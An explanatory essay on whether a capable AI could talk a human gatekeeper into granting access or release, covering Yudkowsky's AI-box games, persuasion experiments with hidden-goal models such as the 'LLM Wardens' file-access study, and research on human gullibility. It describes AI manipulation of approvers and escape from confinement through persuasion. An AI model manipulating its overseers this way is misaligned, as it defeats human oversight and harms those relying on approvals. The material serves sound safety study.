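# Could a capable AI talk a determined human gatekeeper into granting anything?

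## What does it mean to talk a gatekeeper into granting anything?

Organisations that build or use AI systems often reserve certain decisions for humans. An engineer approves a change to a program before it goes live, an administrator decides whether a coding assistant may read a private folder, and a laboratory's managers decide whether to release a new model. Each of these people is a gatekeeper, someone whose consent an AI needs before it gets something. This safeguard works only if gatekeepers refuse when they should, and an AI that can hold a conversation can try to change their minds.

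Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, presented two opposing views on whether a confined AI could talk its way out in a short dialogue from 2002. One speaker wants to keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers, and doesn't see how it could get out, because "I can always just say no". The other answers that a mind both faster and better than a human one could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Yudkowsky later tested this in role-play games in which he played the AI.

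The two speakers are partly talking past each other. The first is right that the gatekeeper can say no. The second replies that the AI would make the gatekeeper want to say yes, in which case being able to say no doesn't help. So they disagree about whether any text could change what a determined person wants. The first speaker has no proof that such text doesn't exist, and Yudkowsky's second speaker infers that it does from how clever the AI is, without being able to say what the text would be.

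### Any gatekeeper, some gatekeepers, or more approvals

Someone who says that an AI could talk its way past a human may mean any of these:

- The AI could persuade any gatekeeper to grant any request.
- The AI could persuade some gatekeepers to grant some requests.
- Conversation with the AI raises the average rate of approval.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the phrase "superhuman persuasion" in a prediction about where AI is going. The phrase can mean the ability to persuade anyone of anything, or only the ability to persuade better on average than the best humans do. Evidence that an AI is more persuasive on average is not evidence that it can persuade everyone.

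Taken literally, the claim that an AI could talk any gatekeeper into granting any request is false if even one person hears out the AI at its best and still refuses. Successes can make the claim more plausible but can't prove it. If one determined gatekeeper in ten were immovable, an AI could still win over thirty out of thirty about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042), so even a perfect record of that length leaves room for nearly a tenth of people to be out of reach. The claim also covers every request, while Yudkowsky's dialogue is about one, release, and a person who gave in to that might still refuse others.

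The harder problem is that the claim usually concerns an AI that nobody has built yet. If a gatekeeper refuses a current model, or a human acting the part, that doesn't show they could refuse a far more capable system, and a defender of the claim can always reply that the persuader was not good enough. A trend could still count against the claim. If successive generations of AI got better at persuading ordinary people but not determined ones, it would become hard to believe that the next would suddenly persuade everybody.

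One well-documented case would be enough to show that an AI can talk some gatekeepers into granting some requests. It would have to involve a real person who had something real to give, would otherwise have refused, and granted it after a conversation. Few people would doubt this claim, since humans talk one another into bad decisions every day, and no study could refute it by showing that nobody ever gives way. It is more useful to know how often it happens, to whom and over what. Even a low success rate may not be reassuring, because an AI that can ask many times needs to succeed only once. If each conversation had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one grant in a hundred conversations would be 63%. Real conversations would not be independent, because gatekeepers compare notes and someone who has refused ninety times probably does not have a 1% chance of agreeing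 on the next try. Still, the arithmetic explains why a security team would worry about this claim nearly as much as the claim that an AI could talk any gatekeeper into granting anything.

Ordinary experiments can settle only the claim about average approval. Researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation and compare how often each group approves the request. Clearly higher approval after the persuasive conversation confirms the claim for those people and that kind of request, and a precisely estimated difference close to zero refutes it. Neither result reveals much about determined gatekeepers, because the average can rise entirely through people who were already wavering.

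### What counts as talk

Talking a gatekeeper into something means persuading them in a narrow sense, by changing what they believe or do through communication alone, without payment or force. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat persuasion, coercion and exploitation as forms of influence. They define persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist, whereas a coercer offers "irresistible incentives" such as an imminent threat of violence. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which covers AI agents influencing one another, distinguishes persuasion from coercion by the target's reasons for acting. After successful persuasion, the target prefers the requested action. A coercer changes the target's incentives by threatening or imposing costs.

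Bribes and threats therefore fall outside the question, because a gatekeeper who takes money or acts out of fear may still think the request is as bad as before. Impersonation also falls outside it, because an employee who grants access when a message seems to come from her manager never considered whether to trust an AI. Preventing this takes better identity checks rather than stronger resolve. Yudkowsky's rules similarly barred real payments, hired thugs and tricks that get the gatekeeper to type the release words by accident.

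The line between persuasion and bribery or coercion is less clear than the definitions suggest, because promises and threats are also made in words. If an AI says it could cure a disease once released, the gatekeeper may see the good this would do as a reason to release it. If the cure is for the gatekeeper's own illness, the offer looks much more like a bribe.

The question includes manipulation, because a gatekeeper who gives in to a lie has still been talked into it. Manipulation persuades by misleading people or exploiting their biases, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener is free to examine. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and also shames the client about their body. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024),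 a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, makes the same point about arguments that use only the facts on one side.

The evidence is mixed on whether manipulation works better than honest argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind ran studies with 10,101 participants. They gave the Gemini 3 Pro model a covert goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative techniques. On public policy questions, 30.3% of its replies in that condition contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy. On investments and health supplements, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures.

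### A gatekeeper who should always refuse, and an approver who usually should not

The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's dialogue knows before the conversation starts that the right answer is no, whatever the AI says. Such a person doesn't need to find the flaw in an argument before rejecting it, and they lose nothing by refusing in a game.

Most people who approve things for AI systems are in nearly the opposite position. Their work is sign-off, the routine approval or refusal of requests, and most of those requests are legitimate. Someone who receives 1,000 requests, ten of them bad, could stop all ten by refusing everything, but would also block 990 that should have gone ahead. An approver has to judge each request on its merits, which means considering the arguments for it. The bad requests are also mixed in with many good ones that look like them.

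Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, studied decisions of this kind. Their 120 participants each talked with an AI about which job candidate to hire, how much of their file system to open to a coding assistant, which strategy to pitch to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four conversations the AI had a hidden goal, such as gaining read and write access to the user's whole home directory. Participants decided as the adversarial AI wanted 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a second AI, the "warden", watched the conversation and privately warned them of manipulation. With honest assistants, however, the warden lowered the rate at which people made the appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points. A test of a gatekeeper who may approve some requests therefore needs to measure both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, while a test of one who must always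 refuse needs to measure only wrongful approvals.

In the file-access case, participants with a warden often responded to a justified request by offering a compromise, such as uploading particular files or pasting in the relevant text. An approver can usually bargain like this, but the gatekeeper in a game about release can only say yes or no.

Evidence about one of these people may therefore not apply to the other. If a volunteer holds out for two hours against an imagined superintelligence, that shows that a person can stick to a fixed answer under pressure, but not that she would pick out ten bad requests from a thousand. The participants in the warden study had no prior reason to refuse, and the researchers had mixed in honest assistants to make people less suspicious of the AI, so their 65.4% is a poor guide to what a forewarned and determined person would do. Not all of the 65.4% is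 due to the AI either, since everyone decided with some assistant and a few would presumably have picked the weaker candidate or the worse fund unaided.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Most of the large experiments ask about opinions, and they share a design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement, talk with a language model that has instructions to argue for a particular stance, and rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, took the average of three ratings from 0 to 100 and gave their control group a chat with an AI on a neutral subject. In its simplest form the persuasive effect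 is

effect = (average final rating after persuasion) − (average final rating in the control group)

with statistical adjustment for where people started. The control matters because ratings drift between two askings even when nobody argues for anything. If the persuaded group goes from 40 to 52 while the control group goes from 40 to 42, the effect is 10 points, and the other two points would have appeared anyway.

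Researchers report this result in percentage points, which are easy to misread. An effect of 10 points on a rating scale means that the average rating ended up 10 points higher, not that 10% of people changed their minds. For example, an invented group of 100 people might all begin below the midpoint of 50, and so oppose some proposal, while the control group's ratings, for simplicity, stay the same.

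| Where they start | What happens | Average shift | Now in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 30 | Everyone moves to 40 | 10 points | 0 of 100 |
| All at 30 | 20 people move to 80, the rest stay | 10 points | 20 of 100 |
| All at 45 | Everyone moves to 55 | 10 points | 100 of 100 |

The same average shift in opinion can have very different consequences for anyone relying on gatekeepers, depending on who moves. If everyone moves from 30 to 40, everyone still refuses, with a little less conviction. If 20 people move a long way, 20 gatekeepers grant the request. A determined gatekeeper presumably starts near 0, where even a uniform shift of 40 points changes no decision. The relevant evidence is therefore a minority who move very far, which an average cannot reveal.

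Some studies do count the people who switch sides. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, 48% of the people who began opposed and talked with an AI ended up in support, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with the various groups of humans. This measure is closer to what a gatekeeper study would need, but it counts a move from 49 to 51 the same as a move from 5 to 95. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish a "flip" across the midpoint from the strengthening of an existing view. Starting out opposed does not in itself protect people from persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed and 9.4 points overall, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to rise. But disagreeing with a statement in a paid survey is very different from having resolved to refuse.

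Changing a gatekeeper's opinion is also different from getting them to grant a request. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions. In their second study, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in their first study, success at changing opinions had almost no correlation with success at getting signatures (r = 0.05). Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. An AI might therefore improve a gatekeeper's opinion of a request and still be refused, or get a yes without changing their opinion.

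Approval rates also need careful reading when most requests would be approved anyway. Suppose an approver would normally pass 95 requests in 100 but passes 98 under the influence of a persuasive AI. The average effect is only 3 points. But if the AI's arguments did not turn any approvals into refusals, three of the five requests that would have been refused went through. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024), a paper on statistical method, defines the persuasion rate as the number of people moved divided by the number who would not have given the desired response without the message. Here it is 60%. For a gatekeeper who would otherwise refuse every time, the average effect and the persuasion rate are the same.

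## What happened in the AI-box games, and what do they show?

An AI-box game is a typed conversation between two people, one playing a confined AI and the other a gatekeeper who can release it. The AI's player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out. Yudkowsky designed his games to test a gatekeeper who has decided in advance to refuse. He began playing because real people kept taking the side of the first speaker in his dialogue. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that the point was "to show that they are wrong".

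Yudkowsky didn't think of the experiment as a game in the usual sense. He told another member of the list that both sides in a role-play should have a fair chance of winning, but if the AI's player had turned out to have no chance in the experiment, "that would have been a fair answer to the question".

### The rules and the reasons for them

The first two games had only two rules, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second game and announced it in July 2002 in *AI-Box Experiments*. He wrote that he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI's player in those games, but wished he had thought of its rules for the gatekeeper sooner. His two best-known wins therefore came under looser rules than later players used.

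The gatekeeper has to keep talking to the AI for the agreed time, and can't leave to listen to music or destroy the AI as soon as it argues for its freedom. A gatekeeper who refused to listen would win without testing whether words can move someone who does. Yudkowsky recommended at least two hours because typing is slow. If the gatekeeper chooses to continue past the agreed time, the AI's player can still win, and at least two of the wins described below happened that way.

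Only a voluntary release counts, so the AI's player doesn't win even if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could clearly use to escape. A real AI might well prefer such routes, but Yudkowsky excluded them because he was defending a claim about taking over a mind through text. The AI's player can't use real payments or threats, but the AI can promise the gatekeeper anything within the story. The only real money is a "handicap" that the AI's player pays if the gatekeeper refuses, which gives the gatekeeper a small reason to hold out.

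The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. They don't have to answer an argument or pretend to believe in the AI. Yudkowsky had to allow all this because his opponents claimed that they could always say no. Requiring them to be reasonable would have tested a weaker claim.

In the game's story, only the gatekeeper has the power and the right to release the AI. Yudkowsky granted that a real AI might escape by talking to a night janitor with a phone, but that would test lax security. The gatekeeper also can't consult real friends or insist that the AI persuade a committee, because the dispute was about one person's resolve. Yudkowsky suggested that others try committee versions and said he had no time to run them himself.

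The AI's player also decides the result of any test in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can provide one, and if the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI's player can announce that a week has passed. Without this rule, a gatekeeper could win by asking for something no human player could produce. But the gatekeeper can't check a surprising claim in the game as a careful person normally would, by sleeping on it or asking someone who knows more. The gatekeeper can still decide not to care, which Yudkowsky explicitly allowed.

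Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky didn't want the players to worry about being embarrassed afterwards, and he wanted to stop sceptics from reading the winning argument and claiming it would never have worked on them.

### Who won

In March 2002 Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out, with $10 at stake, and in July David McFadzean did the same with $20 at stake. People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. By his own account he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He also said these later opponents seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them.

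The longest series is one of the hardest to assess. According to *AI boxing*, a LessWrong Wiki page kept by members of the online forum, Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, with no time limit and with people he approached himself. The page credits Corwin and Yudkowsky together with success on many but not all occasions and gives no separate count for Corwin. A forum reader, warning that the memory was "extremely fallible", recalled a series that appears to be his, in which everyone released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who thought AI research immoral and would discuss it only up to a point. If that is right, Corwin did far better than anyone else, but one reader's uncertain memory is weak evidence for such a striking result.

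A player called Tuxedage has left the fullest public account of a series of games. In January 2013 he lost to a gatekeeper who held out for six hours. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes the two games he played that September, one in each role. As gatekeeper, he persuaded the AI's player to give up after 80 minutes. As the AI, he beat SoundLogic, who had won every earlier game as gatekeeper and who paid $20 to play and another $40 for losing. Tuxedage had required the gatekeeper to read and answer each message properly, because Yudkowsky's rules allowed a gatekeeper to type "k" every time.

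He then played the two highest bidders and lost both games. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 more for giving in. The winnings went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Yudkowsky's work. One gatekeeper, Alexei, had called the earlier releases "weak sauce" and said it was not that hard to say no. He asked for a rule change that let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the story, and he held out for two and a half hours. The other, an anonymous player, lasted five hours. Tuxedage later beat another anonymous gatekeeper and gave his record as three wins and three losses. That total appears to include his win as gatekeeper, which would make his record as the AI two wins and three losses.

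Some losses did not involve a practised player. Dorikka's *AI Box Log* is the full conversation from a game in which the gatekeeper refused to release an AI played by MileyCyrus. Two people who won as the AI already knew their gatekeeper. pinkgothic's *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015) includes most of the conversation, published with the gatekeeper's consent. Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes giving in after about four hours to a housemate called Ra, who was typing from another room. Datawitch had been sure of winning and had planned simply to break character and refuse.

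| When | AI's player | Gatekeeper | Real money | Gatekeeper's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to gatekeeper for refusing | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to gatekeeper for refusing | Released |
| After 2002 | Yudkowsky | Three people | Offers in the thousands | One released, two refused |
| Not stated | Justin Corwin | 26 people | Not stated | No reliable count |
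| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | Not stated | Refused |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not stated | Refused |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 for releasing | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 for releasing | Refused |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 for releasing | Refused |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not stated | Released |
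| Not stated | MileyCyrus | Dorikka | Not stated | Refused |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Released |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |

Leaving out Corwin, the AI's player won seven of these 14 games. A human played the AI in all of them. A hobbyist has published a recreation of the game using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but Claude played the gatekeeper, so the recreation provides no evidence about how well a human gatekeeper would resist a model.

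### The argument over secrecy

Most of these conversations remain private. When a member of the mailing list asked for the transcripts in 2002, Yudkowsky refused, saying that sceptics who don't know what happened "have a harder time logicking themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know the "human root password", the equivalent of the password that gives full control of a computer. He later said that he had used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

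His worry is reasonable. Someone reading a transcript sees an argument that worked on another person, and a skilled player would have used a different one on the reader. But if neither player may describe the conversation, readers can't tell a false report of a win from a true one.

The first comment on pinkgothic's transcript included almost exactly the sentence Yudkowsky had predicted, "I would never do what the Gatekeeper did here". But the same commenter found the transcript very convincing evidence that someone would let a real boxed AI out, even if the commenter wouldn't. Another commenter still had trouble believing the result but accepted that the game was real, which they had not accepted about the secret games. Publication therefore seems to have made the case more convincing, at least to the few people who commented. pinkgothic had assumed that Yudkowsky would object to publication,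 but learned after writing to him that this was a misreading.

The players' privacy is a better reason for keeping logs closed. Datawitch said things during the game that they didn't want on a public forum, and thought the conversation would have gone differently if they hadn't expected privacy. One commenter there proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer only a few questions, such as whether the AI's player had offered a real bribe or whether the gatekeeper had given in to publicise the danger of AI. Tuxedage had already done something similar. The gatekeeper from his first game read the log of his win over SoundLogic and confirmed to Tuxedage that he had reported the result truthfully and kept to the rules. This makes a simple hoax less likely, although that gatekeeper came from the same small community as the players.

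Yudkowsky also welcomed a proposal by Hal Finney, a member of the list, that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons to keep the AI confined. Readers could then judge how firmly the gatekeeper had meant to refuse, with no loss of privacy. No such questioning accompanies any of the wins above.

### Reasons to doubt the wins

Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if every report is honest, someone playing the gatekeeper may release the AI for reasons a real gatekeeper wouldn't have.

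Some gatekeepers may have wanted to lose. Many of the players worried about advanced AI, and a story in which the AI gets out helps to spread that worry. According to pinkgothic, some people suspected that Yudkowsky had won by persuading a gatekeeper that losing would help in this way. His protocol bars the AI's player from offering real-world considerations, so such an appeal would break the rules, but only the two players would know. Curiosity could have a similar effect. The gatekeeper whom Yudkowsky beat in his later series wrote afterwards that he had intended to be indifferent to the stakes because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

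The results fit that suspicion fairly well. In the five games known to have involved hundreds or thousands of dollars, the AI's player won once. In the five with known stakes of $60 or less, including two with no money, the AI's player won every time. This is suggestive but far from conclusive, because people who pay a lot to play may be more stubborn, and Alexei had changed the rules in his favour. The $750 to MIRI was also not a pure loss for a gatekeeper who might have given the institute money anyway.

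Yudkowsky's players were also a poor sample of gatekeepers. His stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them, because he wanted to change their minds. Some later players had the opposite view. Before their game, Alexei told Tuxedage that a real superhuman AI would have a 99% chance of beating him. Tuxedage admitted that he had not repeated Yudkowsky's test, since his gatekeepers already believed that they could lose to such an AI.

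The most obvious limitation of these games is that the gatekeeper has nothing real to release. A commenter on Datawitch's report objected that Datawitch knew Ra was not a dangerous superintelligence, so letting Ra out is weak evidence about what Datawitch would do if the danger were real. It's not clear, though, that this makes the game too easy for the AI's player. In a forum discussion called *AI Box Role Plays*, one side argued that a real gatekeeper would be harder to persuade because the whole world is at stake. The other answered that a real gatekeeper might decide that opening the box would have better consequences, whereas a role-player who wants to win can ignore everything in the story. Both points seem right to some extent. A real AI could offer a gatekeeper a real cure, which Ra could not, but the gatekeeper would also have far more reason to be afraid.

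Yudkowsky's rules also remove safeguards that a real organisation could keep, such as letting the gatekeeper wait a week or ask a colleague, or requiring several people to agree. pinkgothic thought Tarwedge "would make a great Gatekeeper in real life" with time to step away and consult other people. A third party who reviewed that game accepted the win but was concerned that the players had agreed at the start that competent people had built the AI, which may have made Tarwedge more trusting than he needed to be. He also released the AI two minutes after the agreed time had run out, because he had forgotten to check the clock.

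### Why a win still counts for something

However, the game is very hard for the AI's player, a human of ordinary ability who has a few hours to persuade a gatekeeper who knows what is coming and can win by typing "no" until the time runs out. Anyone who thinks a superhuman AI could never persuade them has to explain why amateurs sometimes persuade gatekeepers. Datawitch accepted that the stakes in the game are lower than in reality, but pointed out that the gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, against an opponent who isn't superintelligent.

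The argument is that if a weaker persuader can win, a stronger one can too, but this holds only if the same gatekeeper would give in outside the game. A win that depended on the gatekeeper's curiosity, or on not caring about $20, doesn't carry over to a real decision, however clever the AI is, but one that depended on changing what the gatekeeper thought was right might. Without the logs, nobody can tell which kind the secret wins were, and even the gatekeepers may not know why they gave in.

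The wins are more informative about gatekeepers' confidence. Four gatekeepers recorded an estimate of the AI player's chances before the game. Tarwedge gave 0%, the anonymous gatekeeper less than 1%, Alexei 2%, and SoundLogic 10%, up from 1% before he heard about Tuxedage's earlier games. If those estimates had been accurate, the expected number of releases in the four games would have been about 0.13, but there were two. Players who win write up their games more readily, so four games prove little, but the estimates were probably too low.

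People arrive at a figure like 1% by trying and failing to think of an argument that would move them. Yudkowsky replied that such a person's brain "is running a search that hasn't yet turned up a path", which doesn't mean that no path exists. Although he had won, Alexei agreed, calling his inability to imagine a persuasive argument "a terrible method of estimating" how likely he was to be persuaded. He thought he had come close to losing a couple of times.

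People playing the AI could be overconfident too. Tuxedage put his chance of winning at 90% against Alexei, before the change of rules, and at 85% against the anonymous gatekeeper. He lost both games, which would happen only 1.5% of the time if both figures were right (0.10 × 0.15). Right after refusing him, the gatekeepers put his chance against an average person at 80% and 90%. Tuxedage wondered whether this was "post-purchase rationalization", the tendency to think well of something after paying for it. He also asked whether his one win up to then came from skill or luck, and left readers to decide.

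### Unreported games and unaccepted bets

The seven wins in 14 games may overstate how often the AI wins, because a release makes a better story than a gatekeeper saying no for two hours and is more likely to be published. One commenter on Datawitch's report had won as gatekeeper without publishing anything, and wondered how many others had done the same. SoundLogic's earlier victories are also known only from a remark in Tuxedage's account.

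Suppose that AI players really win 10% of games, and that players report 90% of those wins but only 30% of the losses. Out of 100 games, there would be 10 wins and 90 losses. The public would hear of nine wins (90% of 10) and 27 losses (30% of 90), so the published win rate would be

9 / (9 + 27) = 25%

which is two and a half times the true rate, without anyone having lied. The same calculation can run backwards. If wins are three times as likely as losses to reach the public, a published win rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 25%.

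These reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage reported losses as well as wins, so the bias probably affects their own records less than it affects which other players we hear about. If the true win rate were 1%, it would typically take about 700 games to produce seven genuine wins, and nearly all of those games would have gone unreported. Tuxedage spoke of "many many" games, but 700 would be a lot for a pastime that its players describe as exhausting. Unreported losses could easily mean that AI players win far less than half the time, but they are much less likely to account for all the wins.

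Some sceptics have offered to bet that they could hold out as gatekeeper. In the discussion of Datawitch's game, one person offered to play at odds of ten to one, staking $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, or as much as $100,000 against $10,000, with a respected forum member as referee. Another offered the same odds and the same minimum. At those odds, an AI player breaks even by winning 1 game in 11, or about 9%, so anyone who expected to do better had a reason to accept. The first person predicted that nobody would, and nobody in that discussion did.

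This is some evidence, though not strong, that experienced players don't expect to beat a gatekeeper who has a lot of money to lose. A challenger would be risking $1,000 on a game that several AI players gave up because they found it so unpleasant, against someone who had chosen to bet because they thought they couldn't be persuaded. The evidence also concerns only human persuaders. One of the commenters who wanted to bet expected to win against any human, but claimed nothing about a superhuman AI.

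### Which claims the games bear on

A single genuine win in these games would show that someone determined to refuse can be persuaded, but without a control group the games can't show whether talking to an AI raises approval rates on average. The best candidate for such a win is the published game between pinkgothic and Tarwedge, because readers can examine most of it and Tarwedge had put his chance of giving in at zero. However, Tarwedge's computer restarted during the game, so part of the log is reconstructed from memory, and he gave up only a win in a role-play with a friend. The game therefore shows that someone certain of refusing can change their mind in conversation, but not that they would do so if they could release something dangerous.

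The AI players' losses show only that humans could not win every time. Yudkowsky lost twice when the stakes rose, and Tuxedage failed against three of five people despite preparing much more than they expected. The wins show that a person can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper, but not that a sufficiently capable AI could persuade any gatekeeper of anything. That depends on how much more persuasive than a human it is possible to be, which no AI-box game has measured.

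## Are people hard to persuade?

Even a very capable persuader will struggle if people are good at resisting persuasion. Some psychologists think they are, arguing that humans evolved to check what other people tell them and that propagandists, advertisers and campaigners change far fewer minds than most of us suppose. Others think people believe most of what they hear and start to doubt only when something prompts them.

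### Why listeners check what they hear

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to judge whether to believe a message and its source. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans must have such checks because listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect on listeners and do best by choosing whatever words will produce it, true or not. These interests sometimes match, as when a parent teaches a child, but usually they overlap only in part.

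If speakers could routinely exploit listeners, people would lose by listening and would have no reason to continue. But people depend heavily on what others tell them. Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners trust the right people often enough for communication to benefit both sides on average, and that the ability to judge whom to trust evolved together with the ability to communicate.

This should reassure a gatekeeper only partly. Someone who gains a little from 999 honest conversations can lose a good deal in the thousandth and still be better off for having listened, so the argument doesn't imply that anyone can resist every deceiver. The speakers in this evolutionary account were also human, with roughly the same abilities as their listeners, so it gives no reason to think that vigilance would protect people from a much more capable speaker.

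People can be vigilant and still trust others. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. We walk among strangers without hesitation, but we also keep track of where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. Children seem to have something like this early on. By the age of two they often contradict statements they believe to be false, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been kind and accurate. The paper surveys a wide range of research rather than testing one theory, and Sperber and colleagues call several of their assumptions "rather speculative".

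### What people check

People judge a speaker partly by whether she seems to know the subject and mean well. That judgment can change with the subject, so you might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging each person on each topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very fast. In a study by the psychologists Willis and Todorov, people who saw photographs of faces for a tenth of a second gave trustworthiness ratings that correlated at 0.73 with those of people who could look for as long as they liked.

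That shows that people judge quickly, but they may still judge badly. Even people with training find it hard to tell from someone's behaviour that they are lying, including when the liar is three years old. Vigilance therefore can't depend mainly on noticing signs of lying in a speaker's behaviour.

People also compare a message with what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues suggest that this takes little extra effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind, and any contradiction then tends to show up. If a drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant around the corner, you ignore him. If you guessed that Gil was in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you correct your guess. When you are confident in both the source and your own belief, you have to become less confident in one of them. However, people compare the message only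 with the few beliefs that come to mind, so they can accept it even though it conflicts with something else they know.

A speaker who expects doubt can give reasons. In one of the paper's examples, Andy thinks their friend Steve has no girlfriend. Barbara disagrees but knows Andy won't take her word for it, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may already know about the visits without having connected them to a girlfriend. Once he does, he has a reason to change his mind that doesn't depend on trusting Barbara's opinion.

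A gatekeeper has most cause to worry about arguments. According to Sperber and colleagues, a listener's reliance on coherence may give the speaker "an opportunity to get past his defences". You can distrust someone completely and still accept a valid proof from them. Distrust still helps against most arguments, because they need some premises that the listener can't check. But an argument that relies only on what the gatekeeper already believes is no weaker for coming from a suspect source.

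"Why Do Humans Reason?" proposes that people reason mainly to convince others and to evaluate others' arguments. This would explain why they readily find support for their own side but rarely look for objections to it. When people who disagree all want the right answer, this works well, because each side supplies arguments the other would miss. When nobody disagrees, people become overconfident. This may partly explain why gatekeepers in the AI-box games put their chances of giving in so low. They had been looking for arguments against their own position by themselves, which people do badly if the paper is right.

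### Mercier's case against gullibility

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the 2010 paper, has used the theory to argue against the idea that people are gullible. His *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) defines strong gullibility as a tendency to accept harmful messages through undue deference, and argues that the psychological evidence counts against it. Many psychologists had concluded the opposite. Darwinian Business' *Not Born Yesterday, by Hugo Mercier* (2022), a review of the book in which he later expanded the argument, notes that social psychologists spent some seventy years after the Second World War documenting people's weakness for social influence, including in famous conformity experiments.

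In a 2020 book, Mercier argues that attempts to persuade the masses nearly always fail. Medieval priests despaired of peasants who would not follow Christian teaching, and Nazi propaganda, in his account, could not even make Germans like the Nazis. He thinks people more often reject true and useful messages, such as the case for vaccination, than accept false ones. If so, gatekeepers may need as much help granting good requests as refusing bad ones.

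Mercier explains many absurd beliefs by distinguishing what people profess from what they act on. One example is the online rumour that a senior political figure ran a child sex ring from the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* recounts that millions of believers passed it on, and that one man stormed the restaurant with a rifle and shot open the door to a computer closet. If millions had believed the story as firmly as they believe that fire burns, one would expect more than one of them to have acted on it. This supports Mercier, since most people who repeated the rumour apparently had other reasons for doing so. But it is less reassuring for anyone relying on gatekeepers, because one person did act.

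Companies can have good reason to spend heavily on advertising even if people are hard to persuade. Mercier argues, in a passage quoted by Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, that many brands of soda, toothpaste or detergent are virtually identical, so a shopper loses nothing by letting an appealing advert decide between them, while the company gains a lot. The reviewer accepts that responding to such nudges doesn't make anyone gullible, but points out that it also creates opportunities for manipulation. An approver is in the shopper's position whenever a request seems too minor to argue about. Being easily swayed does no harm if the request is as minor as it looks, but an AI with a hidden goal would want its requests to look minor.

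The historical cases are also hard to interpret. There is no control group of Germans who lived under the Nazis without propaganda. And a poster or a radio speech reaches people who may distrust its source and can't argue back, whereas a conversation lets the persuader hear each objection and answer it.

### What campaigners achieve on the doorstep

Political campaigns provide better evidence, because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 field experiments from American elections and ran nine studies of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom Americans vote for in general elections is zero.

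| Kind of election and contact | Average effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, phone or face-to-face contact in the last two months, including the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, survey soon afterwards | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, later survey | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
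| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

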